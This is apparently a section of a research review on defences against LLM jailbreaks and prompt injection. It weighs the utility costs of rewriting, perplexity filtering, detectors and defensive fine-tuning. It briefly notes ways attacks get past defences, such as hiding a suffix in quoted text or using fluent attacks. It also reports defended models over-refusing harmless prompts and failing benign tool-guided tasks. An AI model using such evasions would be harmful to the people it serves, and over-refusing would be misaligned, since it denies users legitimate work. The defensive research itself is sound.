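Mai and colleagues group four of the defences under "prompt modification", but only SmoothLLM rewrites the user's words. The other three add safety text: a reminder to behave responsibly, an optimised string called PAT, or, in ICD, an example of a refusal. The percentages below are averages over the seven models, calculated from the paper's results for each one.

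| Defence | Accuracy | ASR | Refusals of harmful-sounding requests | USEIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 41 | 15 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity filter | 51 | 41 | 15 | 0.63 |
| SmoothLLM | 51 | 33 | 24 | 0.64 |
| Safety reminder | 51 | 25 | 40 | 0.61 |
| PAT | 44 | 34 | 30 | 0.59 |
| ICD | 46 | 28 | 38 | 0.59 |

SmoothLLM lowered accuracy by at most one point on any model, but it raised refusals on all seven, from 11% to 29% on Vicuna. The added refusals are a real drawback, though most ordinary prompts don't sound harmful. The small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about the effect on essays or code, because models can often still answer multiple-choice questions when the wording is damaged.

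SmoothLLM's advantage on the index is negligible. Without rounding, the averages above give about 0.637 with SmoothLLM and 0.636 without a defence. The extra refusals cancelled out nearly all of the benefit from fewer successful attacks. This result depends on weighting the three measures equally, and a developer whose users rarely face attacks might reasonably weight them differently.

### What common measures miss

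A model can get a low exact-match score because it formats its answers wrongly, even when it knows them. In USEBench, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 18% with no defence, while the next version scored 54%, largely because the older model often failed to put its answer in the required format. A fine-tuned defence called SafeUnlearn raised the older model's score to 50%. Mai and colleagues read the replies and concluded that the model had become better at following the format, not more knowledgeable. A rewriter that deleted the formatting instruction could cause a similar drop in the score without making the model worse at answering the questions. Formatting failures still matter when a program has to read the answers.

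An answering rate counts wrong answers as well as correct ones, so it can rise mostly because a model gives more wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a factual question several times and then answer it with the original and the paraphrases in view. GPT-3.5's answering rate rose from 49% to about 81%, but its correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

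A win rate can score open-ended answers, which exact matching can't, but a fluent reply may win even if it ignores a requirement. The judge also needs to see the user's original prompt. If the rewriter changes "three bullet points" to "bullet points" and the judge reads only the rewritten prompt, it has no basis for marking down an answer with five points.

### Rewriting only flagged prompts

The simplest way to limit the damage is to rewrite fewer harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues recommend using a detector to decide which prompts to rewrite, so that a false alarm makes the answer somewhat worse instead of causing a refusal.

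Their windowed perplexity filter, which flags a prompt if any ten-token chunk is too improbable, flagged 8.87% of ordinary instructions on average across five models. Suppose that rewriting lowers accuracy by 10 points on the prompts it touches. If the filter decides which ones those are, the overall loss is

$$0.0887\times10\approx0.9\text{ points}.$$

The rate depends on which model calculates the perplexity. It ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco, which would make the overall loss between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

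This calculation assumes that rewriting harms flagged prompts no more than others. It may well harm them more, because language models assign low probability to code, part numbers and error messages, which are also the text that rewriting damages most easily. With a 30-point loss on flagged prompts, the overall loss would be about 2.7 points, and it would fall mostly on people whose prompts contain such text.

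A perplexity filter also misses fluent attacks. In USEBench, it didn't lower the success rate of any of the six attacks, so a developer who relies on it gives up whatever protection the rewriter offered against them.

A trained detector might catch more attacks, but it can also raise many more false alarms when the input changes. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, reports that a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 detector flagged 92% of harmless inputs when they began with text resembling an authoritative instruction, and 72% when they were wrapped in JSON. At a rate of 92%, rewriting only flagged inputs would be almost the same as rewriting all of them. Another detector, DistilBERT, raised few false alarms on code but missed many attacks. A developer needs to measure both kinds of error on the type of text that users will send.

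### Answering the original prompt after a check

RA-LLM and backtranslation use the rewritten text only to decide whether to refuse. If they don't refuse, the user gets the answer to the original prompt, so rewriting can harm ordinary users only by causing a wrong refusal.

Distribution shift can still affect that decision, causing missed attacks as well as refusals. If the model fails to recognise the garbled copy of an attack as harmful, the original attack reaches the target model intact. Had the target model been given the rewritten prompt instead, the rewriting might have broken the attack.

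The method is also poorly suited to prompt injection. If rewriting breaks an instruction hidden in an email, the model continues with the user's harmless task, so there is no refusal to count. The defence would have to compare the actions the agent proposes with and without rewriting, but these might differ because the rewriter damaged an account number.

### Editing as little as possible

Smaller edits lose less information and usually leave the text closer to its original form. A random rewriter can make smaller edits by using a lower edit rate, and a paraphraser might do so by copying numbers, quotations and code exactly and rewording only the rest.

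However, light edits stop only brittle attacks, as SmoothLLM's formula showed. Attackers can also place an attack in any part of the prompt that the rewriter leaves unchanged. For example, if the paraphraser copies quoted text exactly, an attacker can put the suffix in quotation marks.

### Training the target model on rewritten text

If the rewritten prompts keep all the original information but are unfamiliar to the model, a developer with access to the model's weights can train it on similar prompts. Jain and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on randomly split tokens, but later experiments with such training had mixed results. *RoParQ* (2025) proposes training on paraphrased questions so that a model answers consistently when the wording changes.

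The method in *RAISED* uses a more direct objective. Dhouib and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained another copy on clean and injected versions of the same tasks. For both versions, the second copy was trained to match the teacher's predictions on the clean one. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate for Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, while utility without attacks fell by one point, to 83.5%. The attacks were not designed to get around the defence, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

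For a rewriting defence, the developer could replace the injected versions with rewritten harmless prompts. Training would then minimise the same kind of drift, measured between the frozen model on the original prompt and the trained model on the rewritten one.

Training a copy of the model on rewritten prompts to match the frozen model's answers to the originals makes sense only when the rewritten prompt still contains the information needed to answer. If the rewriter has turned "Priya" into "John", the copy has to learn to write "Priya" in reply to a prompt that never mentions her. Training can't restore the missing information, and may teach the copy to invent it. The developer should therefore remove such prompts before training. Harmful requests also need separate treatment, because the frozen model may comply with an attack, and the copy would learn to do the same.

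Defensive training can also teach a model crude shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that fine-tuned models rejected most attacks in standard tests but became considerably less accurate on harmless mathematics and science questions. When a prompt contained two harmless tasks, the models' refusal rate for the second was often above 50% and reached as high as 90%, although they handled the same task correctly when it came alone. A single word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by 40–50%.

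Dhouib and colleagues found a related fault in agents. In one task, the user asked for a password change, and a tool emailed a verification code. Gemma read the code and finished the job, but after defensive fine-tuning it no longer did. Across seven harmless tasks that depended on guidance from a tool, the model with supervised fine-tuning finished none and the one with SecAlign++ finished three, while the undefended and self-distilled models finished all seven. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't measure how common it is. The fine-tuned models failed much as a model does when a sanitiser deletes a useful instruction from an email, even though the instruction was still in their input.
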